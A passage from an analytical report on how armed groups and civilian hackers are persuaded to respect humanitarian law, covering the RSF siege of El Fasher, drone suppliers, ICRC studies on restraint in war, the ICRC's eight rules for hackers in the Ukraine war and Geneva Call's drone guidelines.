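The worst breach came at El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur. The RSF besieged the city from May 2024 and ignored the Security Council's demand the following month that it end the siege. It took the city on 26 October 2025, and its fighters filmed themselves shooting unarmed people. The World Health Organization said that more than 460 patients and companions had reportedly been killed at the Saudi Maternity Hospital. The UN human rights office later documented more than 6,000 killings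 in three days. The RSF's leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, conceded that there had been abuses and promised an inquiry, but outsiders had little reason to trust the RSF to investigate itself.

Drones worsened the harm to civilians. In September 2025 an RSF drone hit a mosque in El Fasher during dawn prayers and killed more than 70 people. In December drones struck a kindergarten and then a hospital at Kalogi in South Kordofan, and the World Health Organization counted 114 dead, 63 of them children. Sudanese officials blamed the RSF. The army also flies armed drones. A person apparently chose the targets in these attacks, so the declaration failed even without weapons that select their own targets.

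Neither side has signed a UN action plan. The UN reported in 2026 that both had appointed officials to work on one, and that the RSF had expressed interest. These may be first steps toward an agreement, but the RSF gains some respectability simply by negotiating.

### The countries behind the drones

The RSF does not make long-range drones, so it must get them from outside. The United Arab Emirates is the country most often accused of supplying them. In January 2024 UN experts said there were "credible" allegations that it had sent weapons to the RSF through an airfield at Amdjarass in eastern Chad. In 2025 Amnesty International identified fragments found in Sudan as parts of Chinese-made guided bombs, of a type that drones drop, and concluded that the Emirates had almost certainly re-exported the bombs. Satellite images have also shown what appear to be Chinese-made drones at the RSF's airfield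 in Nyala.

The Emirates denies arming the RSF and says its flights to Chad carried humanitarian aid. The evidence against it is strong but mostly indirect: flight patterns, wreckage and images. Iran and Turkey have been linked to the army's drones. Sudan's acting foreign minister denied in 2024 that the country had received Iranian weapons.

Governments did try to pressure suppliers, though rarely with much force. A UN arms embargo has covered Darfur since 2004, but not the rest of Sudan. In December 2024 the White House told members of Congress that the Emirates had promised not to arm the RSF. In early January 2025 the United States sanctioned Dagalo and seven companies in the Emirates linked to the RSF, but not the Emirati government. Later that month two of those members of Congress, Chris Van Hollen and Sara Jacobs, said the Emirates was arming the RSF despite its promise. Sudan took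 the Emirates to the International Court of Justice, which removed the case from its list in May 2025 because it had no jurisdiction. In September 2025, six weeks before El Fasher fell, the Emirates joined the United States, Saudi Arabia and Egypt in a statement that called for an end to outside military support.

### Whether a sponsor can restrain a group

The ICRC's view that supporters can influence a warring party rests on the first article of the Geneva Conventions, in which states promise to "respect and to ensure respect" for the rules. On the ICRC's reading, a state that arms a group must not encourage violations and must do what it reasonably can to prevent them. Some governments, including the United States, accept only the duty not to encourage violations as legally binding. The International Court of Justice upheld that duty in 1986, when it found that the United States had encouraged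 violations by giving Nicaraguan rebels a manual that advised them to "neutralize" officials.

The ICRC's guidance from 2021 turns this into practical steps. Before providing support, a state should assess the group's record and whether its leaders control their fighters. It should then agree terms, offer training in the law, check how the group uses the weapons, and reduce or suspend its help if violations continue. It should also plan for the end of the relationship, because the weapons remain after advisers leave.

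Advanced drones suit this approach well because they need spare parts, munitions, software and often foreign technicians, whereas a rifle works for decades without its supplier. A drone supplier could therefore make each new delivery depend on how the group used the last one. This would not work with the cheap commercial drones that most armed groups fly.

In Syria, the United States was the obvious candidate to apply such pressure because it trained and armed the SDF. Human Rights Watch urged it to press the YPG to stop using children. American law bars military aid to governments that recruit child soldiers but does not cover armed groups, and Human Rights Watch asked the United States to apply the same principle to them. It is plausible that the SDF signed the 2019 plan partly to protect its standing with its American partners, though the published record does not show that they demanded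 it.

The main weakness of the idea is that it depends on the sponsor wanting the group to behave. A state that denies sending weapons cannot openly attach conditions to them, and it may care more about who wins than about how the group behaves. If it does withdraw, another supplier may take its place. Anyone who puts pressure on a sponsor also risks their own interests, and Western governments have important military and commercial ties with the Emirates.

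### Why the two cases turned out differently

The SDF gave up much less than the Jeddah Declaration required of the RSF. Children made up a small part of the SDF's forces, and it could replace them with adults. For the RSF, lifting the siege of El Fasher would have meant losing its best chance of controlling Darfur. In terms of the model that Gleditsch and colleagues applied to mines, the RSF had a far greater military advantage to gain from breaking its promise than the SDF did.

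Outsiders could also monitor conduct far more closely in Syria than in Sudan. Geneva Call, the UN and Human Rights Watch all investigated the YPG, and each could compare the group's answers with what families told them. The Jeddah Declaration had no inspectors, and the RSF's siege later kept most independent observers out of El Fasher. Satellite images showed what appeared to be bodies, but only after the killings. Better monitoring would have made the RSF's denials less credible. It might not have stopped the assault, because the fighters who filmed the killings were plainly not worried about witnesses.

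The SDF and the RSF have both sought recognition. The SDF governed territory, depended on Western support and wanted a recognised place in a future Syria, and the RSF's alliance announced a rival government in 2025. The difference between them may lie in whose approval each group needed. Reports of child soldiers would have embarrassed the SDF's most important ally. The RSF had kept its supplies through two years of reported atrocities, so its leaders had little reason to expect that more would have consequences for them.

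Sponsorship seems to me the most important of these differences for drones, because a supplier can act before an attack, while a monitor usually arrives afterwards. But I am judging from two very different wars, and no sponsor has yet openly made drone deliveries conditional on good conduct.

### Geneva Call's pledges in 2025

Geneva Call still collects promises about conduct, now on subjects such as famine and aid access as well as children. Its *Annual Report 2025* counts 15 new written commitments in six countries, nine full reviews of existing commitments, and eight confidential sessions where staff gave armed groups feedback on their compliance. These are the organisation's own figures, and the report gives no total for the breaches its reviews found.

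Many of the pledges are unilateral declarations, including four in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and four in South Sudan. The report also describes three in the Sahel. No Sahel country is among the six, so it is unclear whether the total of 15 includes them. A declaration in a group's own words can fit local circumstances better and is probably easier to sign. But it lacks the deed's fixed text, so outsiders cannot assume the group has agreed to inspections.

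In Sudan, Geneva Call worked with seven armed groups and trained 450 officers. In its surveys in Blue Nile State, residents' sense of safety rose from 2.5 to 4.1 out of 5. It quotes only two groups by name, a faction of the Sudan People's Liberation Movement-North and the Justice and Equality Movement, and both side with the army.

In South Sudan, commanders kept defecting and taking fighters with them, and leaders' promises often failed to reach those fighters. Geneva Call therefore put less effort into persuading leaders and more into training mid-level commanders.

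## Training fighters in the law: the Roots of Restraint study

When Geneva Call turned to training mid-level commanders in South Sudan, it relied on the old assumption that people who have learned the rules are more likely to follow them. Two large ICRC studies of what makes fighters obey the law support this assumption only in part, and they differ on what a trainer should say.

### The 2004 study and the case for orders

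In *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard (2004) asked why fighters break rules they claim to accept. Their largest source was a 1999 survey of some 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones. They also questioned about a hundred current and former fighters in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo, as well as most of the ICRC delegates who taught the law.

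People everywhere accepted the basic principles, whether they drew them from religion or from human rights, but they agreed less about particular cases. Fighters who thought it wrong to attack civilians were much less sure that this applied to civilians who helped the enemy.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard attribute the gap to war's effect on a person's sense of responsibility. Fighters want the esteem of their comrades, and in a close unit the blame for a killing spreads so widely that nobody feels much of it. The study also draws on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's work on obedience to argue that a fighter who regards his commander as legitimate lets the commander decide what an act means. Direct orders to commit crimes seem to be less common than commanders giving no clear order against violations, or hinting that they will tolerate them.

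The study's third explanation is moral disengagement, in which people with ordinary moral standards stop applying them to their own acts. A fighter may see himself as the real victim, or reason that a people fighting for survival cannot risk following rules. He may call a massacre a "mopping-up operation" and the people he killed vermin. Each act makes the next one easier, because stopping would mean admitting that the earlier ones were wrong.

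This is why Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard told the ICRC to teach fighters the law rather than appeal to their moral values. A fighter can convince himself that shooting a prisoner was justified, but it is still illegal, and legal rules are harder to reinterpret than values. They recommended strict orders, practical training and penalties even for minor offences. The ICRC adopted this as its "integration approach", and it still has 32 specialist delegates, most of them former officers, who help state forces build the law into their doctrine, training and discipline.

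When the study reports on whether fighters "apply" the law, it means whether they said they intended to; it did not observe their behaviour in war. The ICRC's work made fighters more likely to acknowledge the rules but had no direct effect on their stated willingness to apply them. Teaching could also backfire with men who had already found excuses for their conduct, since some of them used the law in bad faith to explain away abuses.

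### What the 2018 study changed

Fourteen years later, *The Roots of Restraint in War*, by Terry and McQuinn, reported on two years of research by independent scholars for the ICRC. Andrew Bell, a political scientist, studied 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 of the Philippine army. Other researchers examined two armed groups in Colombia, two in northern Mali and the armed cattle-keepers of South Sudan. They used a national register of victims, interviews, radio broadcasts and the cattle-keepers' songs about their bulls.

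In one of Bell's experiments, Australian soldiers had to advise a commander whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area when the attack would probably kill civilians. Some received no further information. Others learned that the unit's legal officer thought the attack unlawful, that most of their comrades thought it unethical, or both. Officers responded more strongly than enlisted soldiers to the legal advice and to their comrades' opinion, and the two together had the largest effect on officers.

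Another experiment, in both armies, set the share of comrades who held a view on such an operation at a quarter, a half or three quarters. The comrades' opinion shifted soldiers towards restraint, but the effect tapered off above one half, so a trainer may not need to convince a whole unit.

Soldiers in both armies said punishment under their own military law worried them far more than punishment under IHL. Informal norms and "army values" influenced them even more. Such norms can also work against the rules. Australia held 11 formal investigations into hazing and other abuse in its forces between 1971 and 2009, yet new cases kept appearing.

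Terry and McQuinn conclude that the ICRC should teach the law together with the values behind it. A soldier who obeys to avoid punishment may stop when nobody is watching, and one who obeys to fit in will change if his comrades do. Restraint lasts longest in a soldier who has made the rule part of his identity and thinks of an abuse as "not who we are". They also reject the earlier view that a combatant is not morally autonomous, a view that is hard to reconcile with courts' refusal to accept superior orders as a defence.

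The two studies agree more than this suggests. Both hold that comrades influence how fighters behave, and the 2004 study had already listed group conformity among its main causes. They differ over whether an outsider should appeal to values. The later evidence on this is thin, because Bell's experiments recorded what soldiers in two state armies said about an imaginary attack.

An exercise at Australia's Royal Military College came closer to real conditions. Instructors deprived cadets of sleep and food for a week, then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along, and were shocked when they later heard recordings of themselves. The exercise is a good argument for training people under stress, which the college now does. It also supports the older study's warning that knowing a rule poorly predicts what an exhausted person will do.

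### Where to aim in three kinds of armed group

The 2018 study's most useful contribution on armed groups is to explain how their structure determines who sets the norms. The integration approach needs a chain of command to pass orders down, and many groups do not have one.

In a centralised group, the leaders set the norms through doctrine, drill and punishment. The FARC in Colombia expected members to stay for life, filled their days with exercises and political lessons, and executed deserters it caught. It punished rape with death, and the available data suggest its fighters committed relatively little of it. But disciplined fighters carry out bad policies as efficiently as good ones. Under FARC ideology, "class enemies" were legitimate targets. Even allowing for its larger size, the FARC committed more massacres, laid more mines and recruited more children than the ELN, a rival rebel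 group with looser control of its fighters.

A trainer should therefore start with the leaders and with whoever interprets the group's doctrine. He can look for passages in the doctrine that agree with IHL, and for loopholes such as relabelling villagers as "informers". He also needs to meet field commanders, because even a centralised armed group monitors distant fighters less well than a state army can.

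Most armed groups are decentralised. They are shifting alliances of small units, each under a commander who makes most of his own decisions, and outsiders have much more influence over them than they do over centralised groups. In 2012, for example, two groups with similar jihadist beliefs took over parts of northern Mali. Ansar Dine had deep roots around Kidal and relied on the region's established Islamic judges, who endorsed a decision not to use corporal punishment there. MUJAO had weaker ties to Gao, appointed its own judges and cut off the hands of thieves.

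A trainer working with such a group needs to reach its unit commanders and the religious scholars, judges and business owners they listen to. This influence may not last. Ansar Dine's restraint weakened outside Kidal and over time, and its conduct changed sharply after French forces arrested alleged sympathisers.

In South Sudan's community-embedded groups, young men from the cattle camps fight for their communities and then go back to herding. They choose their own leaders, but chiefs, prophets, politicians and wealthy cattle owners compete to decide when they fight and whom they spare. Community-embedded groups usually lack the organisation to count as parties to a conflict under IHL, though they can do great harm.

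Training should go through those authorities, and through customs the fighters already respect. Near Rumbek in 2012, a chiefs' court judging deaths in a cattle raid imposed a much harsher penalty on raiders who had given no warning, because a warning lets women and children flee. During a first-aid course, an ICRC worker asked some young men whether they would challenge an old woman to a wrestling match. When they laughed, he compared her to the people the law protects in war. Customs can also change for the worse. Some leaders in the same country redefined the other side's women and children as "government", so the old protection no longer covered them.

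Terry and McQuinn accept that they cannot generalise far from so few cases. But their advice is much more practical than a standard lecture on the Geneva Conventions, because they tell trainers whom to find first.

### Knowledge, attitudes and conduct

A fighter can know a rule, approve of it and still break it, so a claim that training works depends on whether the researcher measured knowledge, approval or behaviour.

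The best recent evidence on attitudes comes from Bell's *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024), which surveyed 1,126 trainee US Army officers at either the beginning or the end of their courses. Some attended the four-year military academy at West Point, which spends the most hours on the law and ethics of war. The others took a part-time programme at a civilian university or a three-month officer course. The survey asked whether they would risk members of their own unit to limit civilian deaths. Trainees starting all three courses were ambivalent or put their own soldiers first. West Point cadets finishing their course put civilians first, while trainees finishing the other two gave nearly the same answers as those starting them.

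Civilian students showed no such change over their time at university, so growing older does not by itself explain the change in the cadets. But West Point also gives cadets four years of military life, and Bell counts law, ethics and military justice together as "IHL training". His result is therefore weak evidence of what a rebel commander would learn in a few days. Shorter training did have some effect when soldiers had to choose between protecting civilians and achieving a military objective, with no added danger to themselves. The ICRC's *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law*, which presents Bell's full research, likewise finds that concern for their own side's safety and for military advantage makes soldiers less restrained.

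Bell also asked veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their unit leaders. The veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more often than other officers, although the two groups enforced general discipline about equally. The graduates also seemed to stress ethics and civilian protection more, but those differences were not statistically significant. Units whose leaders stressed ethics gave much higher priority to civilians, even after Bell allowed for the units' morale, the threat they faced and several other factors.

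This evidence about conduct relies on veterans' memories. The same veterans described both the leader and the unit, and someone proud of his old unit may well rate both highly. Terry and McQuinn cite an earlier paper in which Bell found that American units whose officers had more intensive training committed less violence against civilians. However, armies do not assign officers to units at random, so other differences between the units could explain some of the result.

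Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, assessed a course given to an American infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq, seven to eight months into a 15-month deployment. The soldiers watched film scenes and discussed them with their own leaders. Afterwards, 97% of those surveyed said the training had made clear how to treat non-combatants, and reports of misconduct fell. The 97% figure measures how well soldiers thought they understood the rules. The fall in reports is a more direct measure of conduct, but soldiers may also have learned what not to admit. The strongest predictor of misconduct was how often and how intensely a soldier had been in combat, which training cannot change.

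Evidence on armed groups is much scarcer. In *Learning How Not to Fire a Gun* (2011), a study of Colombia, Oppenheim and Weintraub argue that political training reduces killings of civilians. When the research appeared in a journal as *Doctrine and violence* (2017), there was still almost no other systematic evidence on how training affects armed groups. Political training means instruction in the group's own cause, so the finding supports the advice to work through a group's doctrine. The FARC's massacres are a reminder that the effect depends on what the doctrine says about civilians.

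Groups also break the law for reasons other than ignorance. Heffes (2023), in *Supporting Engagement with Armed Groups and De Facto Authorities*, lists three: weak capacity or organisation, unwillingness, and a different reading of the rules. His research drew on more than 500 documents from armed groups and on case studies that included interviews with current and former members. The FARC set its minimum recruitment age at 15 in 1982 and raised it to 17 only in February 2015, during peace talks. Heffes's case study concluded that the group used international law for political purposes in negotiations. Teaching the FARC about age limits would probably have achieved little before the talks gave it a reason to raise its own.

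Geneva Call's annual report for 2025, *Preserving Humanity on All Fronts*, states that the organization trained more than 6,500 members of armed groups and de facto authorities that year. This figure measures attendance, not how many people understood the rules, changed their minds or held their fire. The four unilateral declarations from South Sudan, which followed work with 664 members of armed groups, are promises rather than evidence of conduct. Geneva Call also recorded an improved sense of safety in Sudan's Blue Nile State. This is a valuable result for civilians, but people can feel safer for other reasons, such as the front line moving.

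To measure more than attendance, Geneva Call now has a common system for tracking changes in knowledge, attitudes and practices, as well as compliance and protection for civilians. It uses community surveys, visits by headquarters staff and "tracer studies", which generally follow up trainees after a course. Of its results, the nine full reviews of existing commitments in 2025 come closest to measuring conduct. They would be more useful for judging training if Geneva Call published how trained and untrained units of the same group had behaved.

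### When the weapon selects the target

All this research concerns people who decide whether to attack. The fighter watching the market can be influenced by his training, or by a comrade looking at the same screen, until the last second as he steers his drone towards the lorry. With an autonomous weapon system, the human decisions come earlier, and different people may make them.

Training in the law carries over to autonomous drones best in the choice of where and when to use them. A commander deciding where a drone may search, and for how long, has to judge who is likely to be there. Commanders already make such judgements about artillery and mines, and outsiders can sometimes influence them. In April 2017, fighters looted the whole South Sudanese town of Kodok except its hospital, after the ICRC had sent messages to commanders at several levels asking them to spare it. Terry and McQuinn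 think the commanders did so mainly because they wanted the population to stay. A fighter who had received the order could recognise the hospital when he reached it, but with an autonomous drone, someone would have to exclude the building from the search area before launch.

Launching the drone is the last decision in the chain, and comrades may well be present for it. They can object to a launch on market day, but they cannot yet point out a child beside the lorry. The soldiers in Bell's experiments, by contrast, knew what the target was and that civilians would probably die.

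One advantage of deciding early what drones may attack is that a group could do so in a calmer moment. The cadets at the Royal Military College gave way when they were tired and hungry, and research on state armies suggests that leaders most need to repeat the rules just after a unit has lost someone. Drones also remove much of the danger to the operator's own side, and Bell's shorter courses had their best results where protecting civilians did not put soldiers at risk. The fighter might lose his target if he waited for the lorry to leave the market, but waiting would not endanger his unit.

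These advantages depend on somebody using the calm moment to think about civilians. An angry commander can still launch a drone, and a careless setting affects every drone that carries it. Distance makes carelessness easier, because killing from afar or on a screen bypasses the inhibitions people feel at close range, as Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard noted in 2004. An autonomous weapon system also gives people new ways to shift responsibility, since whoever launched it and whoever chose its settings can blame each other.

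Autonomy could also leave fewer comrades in a position to object. Terry and McQuinn describe a similar change among South Sudan's cattle-keepers. A revenge killing with spears required a larger group and might start a battle, whereas guns have made it easier to assassinate someone at home or in an office. A man who can send out ten drones by himself may not have to persuade anyone else or consider what half his unit thinks.

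Fighters have less influence over buying the weapon. In a centralised group, the leaders probably decide, so a trainer can raise the matter when he discusses doctrine with them. In a decentralised group, any unit commander with enough money may buy a drone without asking the others. In such groups, the outside authorities could matter more than training. The judges in Kidal endorsed a general rule about punishment rather than a decision about one thief, and religious scholars could similarly rule that nobody may leave a drone to find its own targets near a market.

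The configuration of the weapon is the hardest decision for trainers to influence. Whoever writes the target profile decides whether the drone attacks only tanks or anything shaped like a lorry, which may matter more for civilians than any choice the fighter makes at launch. A trainer could work with a technician in the group's workshop, but he would need to understand the software. Australian and Philippine soldiers gave poor ratings to military lawyers without combat experience, and a technician might be just as dismissive of a former infantry officer who cannot read the settings. But a volunteer in another country who has never met the fighters may have written the software. He would not attend their training or hear their objections, and he might not know that they were using his work.

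## The Red Cross's rules for civilian hackers

Civilian hackers are hard for ICRC trainers to find because they are scattered, mostly anonymous and often under nobody's command. In October 2023 the ICRC tried to reach them with a public list of rules. Volunteers who write targeting software at home, for fighters they have never met, present much the same difficulty.

### Volunteers in the war over Ukraine

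Hackers had taken sides in wars before Russia invaded Ukraine. *Civilian hackers in war* (Rodenhäuser, 2026) mentions alleged attacks on Georgian government websites in 2008 and the Syrian Electronic Army, which appeared in 2011. Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 drew in far more people. Two days after it began, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov called for a volunteer "IT army". A Ukrainian official said in The Record's *While Russian tanks attack, Ukrainian supporters hack back* that anyone could join its Telegram channel. By October 2023 the channel had 160,000 members.

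On the Russian side, the BBC's *Russian vigilante hacker* described small groups of "patriotic" hackers who attacked Ukrainian websites without direct orders from the state. Killnet, which became the best known of the pro-Russian groups, had 90,000 followers by October 2023. It has always denied having close links to the Kremlin.

It was often unclear who was a volunteer. Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026) links many operations after the invasion to a mixture of Russian state agencies and proxies. In *Meet the hacker armies on Ukraine's cyber front line*, Tidy found that the war had blurred the line between the military and unofficial hackers in Ukraine.

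Most of the groups' operations were simple, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stopped responding, but they disrupted banks, pharmacies, hospitals and railways, usually briefly. Some experts regard these disruptions as little more than a nuisance. Rodenhäuser, a legal adviser at the ICRC, replies that the harm depends on how exposed the target is as well as the hacker's skill, and that a hospital in a war may already be overwhelmed.

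### The eight rules

The ICRC's rules are a selection from hundreds in IHL, in language a hacker can follow. Rodenhäuser later gave the legal source of each.

| Rule | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Do not direct cyber attacks at civilian objects | The principle of distinction, in Additional Protocol I and customary law |
| 2. Do not use malware or other tools that spread by themselves and damage civilian and military objects alike | The ban on indiscriminate attacks, in the same two sources |
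| 3. When planning an attack on a military target, do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians | The duty of precaution, also in both |
| 4. Leave medical and humanitarian facilities alone | Their special protection under the Geneva Conventions, both Additional Protocols and customary law |
| 5. Do not attack what people need to survive, such as drinking water, or plants that could release dangerous forces | Specific bans in both Protocols |
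| 6. Do not threaten violence to spread terror among civilians | Additional Protocol I and customary law |
| 7. Do not incite others to violate IHL | The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on Nicaragua |
| 8. Comply even if the enemy does not | The principle that duties under IHL do not depend on reciprocity |

Rule 7 has the least direct source, because the court was deciding what a government may not encourage, whereas the rule applies to civilian hackers.

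The rules do not forbid hacking itself. A civilian who attacks a military network does not necessarily violate IHL, though he probably breaks the criminal law of the country he targets. The rules apply only to acts connected with an armed conflict. If a gang extorts money from a company in a country at war purely for profit, ordinary criminal law applies instead.

A larger uncertainty is what counts as an "attack", the term on which rules 1 to 3 and part of rule 5 depend. Some states, including Denmark and Israel, count only operations that cause physical damage or something equivalent. The ICRC also counts operations that disable a system. On the narrower view, taking a bank's website offline for an afternoon is not an attack, so rule 1 would not forbid it. Rodenhäuser argues that other duties, such as taking constant care to spare civilians, still make such an operation hard to justify.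 But civilian hackers mostly carry out operations of this kind, so a group could say it accepted rule 1 and change very little. Rule 4 does not have this gap because it covers any operation against a hospital.

The ICRC (2023) also warned that hackers may lose their protection from attack and face prosecution if they take a direct part in hostilities. This appeal to self-interest works rather badly. According to Rodenhäuser, disrupting an army's communications can easily count as direct participation, whereas blocking a civilian website usually does not, so a hacker who chooses the lawful target runs the greater risk of being lawfully attacked. The threat of prosecution applies more evenly to both, since hackers rarely qualify as prisoners of war and a state that captures them can try them under its own law.

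### Four obligations for states

The ICRC published four obligations for states alongside the rules. A state is responsible for hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, under the general law of state responsibility. It must not encourage anyone to violate IHL, as the Nicaragua judgment held. It must take feasible steps to prevent violations by hackers on its territory, which the ICRC derives from the duty to ensure respect in the first article of the Geneva Conventions. It must also prosecute war crimes and suppress other violations, as the Conventions require.

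States can avoid the first obligation fairly easily. According to Rodenhäuser, a government that encourages volunteers to form a loose online group, or gives them tools to use as they please, is not legally responsible for what they do. It probably is responsible if its army or intelligence service tells them to attack specific targets. The second obligation covers some cases that the first does not, because it forbids a state to supply tools for use against civilian targets even if the volunteers choose the targets.

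### Refusals, then promises

The first replies were hostile. Killnet's leader, who calls himself Killmilk, asked the BBC, "Why should I listen to the Red Cross?" PC Gamer's *Red Cross issues rules of engagement to war-focused hacker groups* reported that the IT Army had not decided whether to follow the rules and said that doing so could put one side at a disadvantage. Anonymous Sudan, a pro-Russian group, called the rules "not viable".

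The Record's *'War has no rules'* reported other refusals. A pro-Ukrainian group called Hdr0 replaced the front page of the Russian Red Cross's website with its own message, and said on Telegram that the Red Cross had no authority to lay down rules. Sean Townsend, spokesman for the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, argued that, compared with bombing, hacking was one of the most humane ways to hit an enemy's infrastructure. An Anonymous channel said the ICRC should first explain its position on its Russian and Belarusian "branches", which the channel accused of helping to abduct Ukrainian children. National Red Cross societies are separate from the ICRC, but the distinction evidently mattered little to people who saw the whole movement as compromised.

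Within days the two largest groups had changed their answer. BBC's *Ukraine cyber-conflict* reported that Killmilk now agreed to "the terms and rules of the Red Cross" and called this a first step towards peace. The IT Army promised to "make best efforts to follow the rules", even if it lost an advantage, but other groups still refused.

Neither group appears to have agreed to any monitoring, and the IT Army's promise was vague. The IT Army also said that attacks on health care had long been a red line, so on that point it promised no change.

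### What the groups did next

There is no good evidence that the major reduction in attacks the BBC expected took place. Neither Rodenhäuser's article nor the ICRC's later statements on hackers measure whether Killnet or the IT Army changed its targets after October 2023. The press reports mostly relay what the groups said about themselves.

The IT Army's own statements suggest that it did not fully comply. Five months after its promise, it said it spared humanitarian and health services but still considered the financial sector a legitimate target, even if civilians suffered, according to The Star's *Ukraine 'hacktivists' fighting Russia on digital front* (2024). Rodenhäuser, who consulted the group's website in November 2025, quotes a mission statement that still included "blocking vital financial, infrastructural and government services". Banks are normally civilian objects, so this policy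 is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's reading of the rules. The only evidence of Killnet's compliance is Killmilk's statement.

The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (July 2026) reported a sharp rise in the number of civilian hackers, many of whom did not know the law or ignored it. That finding covers all civilian hackers, including groups that never promised anything, so it does not show that Killnet or the IT Army broke its promise. Researchers could compare the targets each group claimed to have attacked before and after October 2023, but the comparison would be rough because groups exaggerate and members can attack under other names.

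### Persuasion without a commander

The ICRC starts with private talks when a group holds territory, and goes public only as a last resort. With hackers it published the rules first and turned to private talks later, which makes sense when nobody knows whom to contact. In 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where governments sit alongside Red Cross bodies, encouraged dialogue with civilians who carry out cyber operations. A year later Bamber-Zryd wrote that the ICRC was building such a dialogue with "key groups", and estimated that dozens of hacker groups, perhaps over 100, were active in current conflicts. He did not name the key groups or report any results.

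Anonymity makes these talks much harder. A delegate writing to a channel cannot easily tell whether the person answering is its leader, a teenager or an intelligence officer. The ICRC also reports that parties to conflicts have used social media and messaging apps to recruit children, who can join a cyber operation with a smartphone. Online recruiters cannot judge a recruit's age by sight, as an armed group recruiting in person can.

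Hackers also lack several of the reasons other groups have to cooperate. In the ICRC's 2025 survey, 85% of armed groups provided public services, imposed or provided security, or collected taxes. Such a group may need medical supplies for the people it governs, or fear losing their support if it harms them. A hacker group has no population to look after and no prisoners whose families want news, and the people it harms usually live in another country. It also has nothing like a weapons store that Geneva Call could inspect.

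Reputation is the remaining reason hacker groups might comply. Killnet and the IT Army quickly changed their minds about the rules, which suggests that both cared how they looked, though they may simply have wanted the publicity. Looking lawful probably mattered more to the IT Army than to Killnet, because the IT Army was helping a government that depended on foreign support.

Even a leader who means his promise can do little to enforce it. Killmilk's 90,000 followers are an audience he can't discipline. But a channel's administrators decide what is posted on it, and some give members automated tools. An administrator who can't forbid attacks on banks can still make them less likely by no longer promoting them. The ICRC would therefore do best to concentrate on administrators and toolmakers. In its research on restraint, it similarly advises trainers to find the people whom fighters in a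 loose group listen to.

### Appeals to governments and technology companies

Hackers live under governments that have powers the ICRC lacks, such as arrest. In November 2025 Rodenhäuser and colleagues urged states to avoid involving civilians in activities close to hostilities. They said a state that does involve civilians should take them into its armed forces, or at least tell them the risks and the rules. Rodenhäuser's own article suggests public statements by political and military leaders, model codes of conduct and lessons in engineering schools.

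Governments have discouraged civilian hacking before. In 2003 an American agency announced that the government did not condone "patriotic hacking" on its behalf, and some states have reportedly warned their citizens to stay out of the cyber war over Ukraine. But a government may not want to stop its own citizens from hacking its enemy, even though it can reach them, which it often can't do with rebels it is fighting. In Ukraine, a minister had called for the volunteers.

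At the United Nations in July 2026, the ICRC asked states to reaffirm their duty to prevent and suppress violations by hackers, and to agree on practical measures. It was also worried that hackers had begun to use AI, which can make operations faster, larger and more autonomous. It warned that some widely available tools have inadequate safeguards against misuse. Its legal adviser told the UN meeting that states should consider whether existing law is enough or they need new limits, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

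The ICRC's appeals concerning technology companies deal mainly with firms that serve armies. If a data centre holds both an army's data and a hospital's records, the building may become a military objective, and an attack on it could harm both. Rodenhäuser and colleagues advise companies to learn the law, identify the dangers their contracts create for staff and customers, and separate military from civilian systems where feasible. The ICRC asked states to help with this separation. *Life or Death* (2026), an animated ICRC video, explains the risk to the public.

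This advice would protect civilians from attacks on companies, but it does much less about civilians who use a company's products to attack others. A messaging service could close a channel that urges people to attack hospitals, and an AI developer could refuse to help the attackers. Either company would have more immediate influence than a delegate, although users can move to another service or to openly released software. The ICRC's remark about safeguards suggests a similar approach, but in its July paper the ICRC asks states to act and makes no specific request of developers.

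### What this offers for small teams with AI-enabled weapons

A public list of rules suits people whom nobody can identify, because it can be distributed with the software. Anyone who shares code for guiding drones could include a similar list. Several of the ICRC's rules would need little rewording. Under Rule 3, a hacker must stop if he does not understand what his operation might do, which is close to what the ICRC asks of anyone who launches an autonomous weapon system. Rule 7 covers both urging and enabling others to attack civilians, so it could apply to a volunteer programmer who knows how fighters use his work.

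The IT Army's record suggests that groups would first promise to spare targets they already avoid. The group readily ruled out attacking hospitals, which it said it already spared, but kept banks as targets, which it thought worth attacking. A drone team might likewise promise to spare ambulances long before it agreed to stop attacking lorries.

Even a promise to spare hospitals would be harder to keep for a team using autonomous drones than for hackers. A hacker chooses a particular website and can see that it belongs to a hospital, but an autonomous drone attacks whatever fits its target profile. In 2022 the ICRC proposed a digital version of the red cross emblem to show hackers that they had entered a protected computer system. A signal that drones could recognise might likewise mark an ambulance as protected, though it would also help anyone who wanted to find the ambulance.

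In other respects a drone team is easier to deal with than a hacker group. It needs aircraft, explosives and somewhere to launch, and its attacks leave wreckage and witnesses. Hackers who block a bank's website can argue that this is not an attack, but nobody disputes that a drone strike is one. The team may also belong to an armed group whose commander the ICRC already knows, in which case published rules would supplement private talks and training. The rules matter more for a team that answers to nobody, or for a programmer in another country, because there may be no other way to reach them. But relying on voluntary rules that nobody checks would be far more dangerous with drones than with most of the hacking seen so far, because drones kill people, whereas a blocked website can usually be restored.

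## Geneva Call's drone guidelines for Ukrainian forces

In 2025, Geneva Call wrote guidelines on drones, including autonomous ones, with officers from the Ukrainian force that was going to use them. It knew whom to contact, unlike the ICRC with civilian hackers. Geneva Call had started its work in Ukraine with armed groups, but this force belonged to the state.

### From volunteer units to the drone command

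Geneva Call has worked in Ukraine since 2018. According to its report for 2025, it first dealt with independent armed groups on both sides of the war in the east and with the authorities of the self-proclaimed republics in Donetsk and Luhansk. The full-scale invasion of 2022 then drew in volunteers from Ukraine and abroad, many of whom had never heard of the laws of war.

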